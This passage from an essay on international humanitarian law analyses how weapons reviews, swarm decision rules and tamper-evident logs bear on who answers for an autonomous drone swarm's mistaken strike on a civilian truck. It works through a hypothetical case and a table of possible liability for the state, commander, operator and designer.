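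In the Lieber Institute article, Oktenli attributes the study to Boulanin alone and gives a different fourth difficulty, that a commander can't easily foresee the system's conduct. The original study treats this as part of unpredictability. The difference matters because Oktenli calls only the fourth difficulty partly an engineering problem and says that better hardware can't solve the other three. But engineers can help with at least two of the difficulties in the original study, since more thorough testing can make a swarm more predictable and better records can make it easier to investigate.

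### The composition rule in the weapons review

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Oktenli argues that choosing the composition rule is a legal decision as much as an engineering one and belongs in this review. The argument is persuasive because the same drones can be acceptable if a majority must agree to an attack and dangerous if any one of them can start it, a difference that a review of only the cameras and warheads would miss.

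The review has weaknesses. States that haven't joined the Protocol have no treaty duty to carry it out, there are hardly any agreed standards for it, and states don't have to publish the results. Reviewers also can't foresee every place where an army will use the weapon. Software that learns during use might need a new review after each significant change, as it might under the Pentagon's own review process.

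Still, a review can be valuable evidence later. Suppose it approves attacks decided by the leader alone, but only in places without civilian traffic, and the manual repeats this limit. A commander who reads the manual and then uses that mode in a town can hardly claim ignorance of the risk. Bo and colleagues cite experts who similarly say that using a weapon outside the circumstances its review authorized can help to prove intent or knowledge. The composition rule should therefore appear in the manual, in words a commander can understand, as well as in the reviewer's file.

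### What tamper-evident records can prove

A tamper-evident record reveals whether someone has changed it. Oktenli wants a swarm's record to show which sensors agreed, what probability the software assigned to its answer, what influenced that answer, when each step took place and whether the answer shifted back and forth. These details could show who or what chose the vehicle and whether the operator had ten seconds to stop the strike or only two.

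The record can't prove that what the sensors detected was real, because it stays orderly even when an enemy has distorted the swarm's shared picture. Oktenli therefore wants the record-keeping duty to also cover the integrity of incoming data.

Records also can't show what a person was thinking. A log may contain the operator's approval and the picture on the screen, but not whether the operator looked at it. Records can also be lost. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its memory, and if a link is lost, part of the record may never reach the ground. The leader should therefore keep copies of its followers' records and avoid flying into the target.

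### Five drones against a civilian truck

Suppose a commander has approved launchers as a class of target. In the third squad, the leader alone decides which vehicles match, and its five followers strike without checking. The operator has ten seconds to veto each attack. An enemy transmitter beside a road imitates a launcher's radar. A farmer's truck carrying irrigation pipes drives past it, and the leader classifies the truck as a launcher with 95% confidence and sends all five followers. The operator is busy with another squad and doesn't veto the attack. The strike kills the driver and two passengers.

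Devitt explains that a figure like the 95% describes how well an object fits the software's model, not necessarily the real world. It therefore doesn't mean that the vehicle was very likely a launcher. In Devitt's example, a sensor is 95% confident that it has detected an enemy truck, but the object is only cardboard cutouts of wheels.

The log would show the radar signal, the image, the five orders and the unused veto in the right sequence. But investigators could discover that the signal was false only by examining the wreckage, finding the transmitter or comparing the log with another source. If the enemy deliberately drew fire onto a civilian vehicle, the people who did so should answer for it too.

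An attack isn't unlawful just because the attacker was deceived. Investigators would ask whether people had done everything feasible to verify the target. The followers' cameras might have shown the pipes from another angle, so the choice not to use those cameras needs a good explanation.

| Who | What would make them answerable | Likely form |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Its agents failed to take feasible precautions, even if no single person committed a crime | State responsibility, which may include compensation |
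| The commander | Knew the leader confused such trucks with launchers, and used it on a busy road without good reason | A war crime if recklessness is enough; otherwise perhaps a disciplinary or national offense |
| The operator | Recognized the truck as civilian and let the strike proceed | Uncertain, because the operator only failed to act; an active approval would make the case much stronger |
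| The designer | Hid the weakness so that the swarm would hit civilians | Aiding a war crime; merely hiding it to win a contract would probably be a matter for national law |

Now suppose a test three months earlier had revealed this weakness, the company had reported it, and the weapons review had limited the leader-alone mode to areas without civilian traffic. The commander read about the limit in the manual but chose the mode anyway, because a majority vote would have taken another minute. The designer has done what one could reasonably ask. The operator never saw the truck and has probably committed no crime, though whoever gave one operator so many squads to watch should have to justify that decision. The commander is at serious risk of being found responsible under the First Additional Protocol's standard, but might escape conviction at the ICC. The state would find it very hard to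 argue that the deaths were an unavoidable accident.

If the company had instead sent the report to a procurement office that filed it away, a court would probably convict nobody. The commander didn't know, the operator didn't see and the designer didn't hide anything. The official who filed the report was careless, but carelessness is rarely a war crime. The state could still be responsible, because its office had the information and failed to pass it on.

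A lieutenant deceived by the same false signal might also go free, since honest mistakes are not war crimes. But an investigator could ask the lieutenant whether the truck had looked odd, and a court could punish a lieutenant who had ignored a serious doubt. With a swarm leader in the lieutenant's place, the investigator has to look for evidence of such doubt from the commander who gave the order half an hour earlier or the engineer who tested the software months before, though neither saw the truck.
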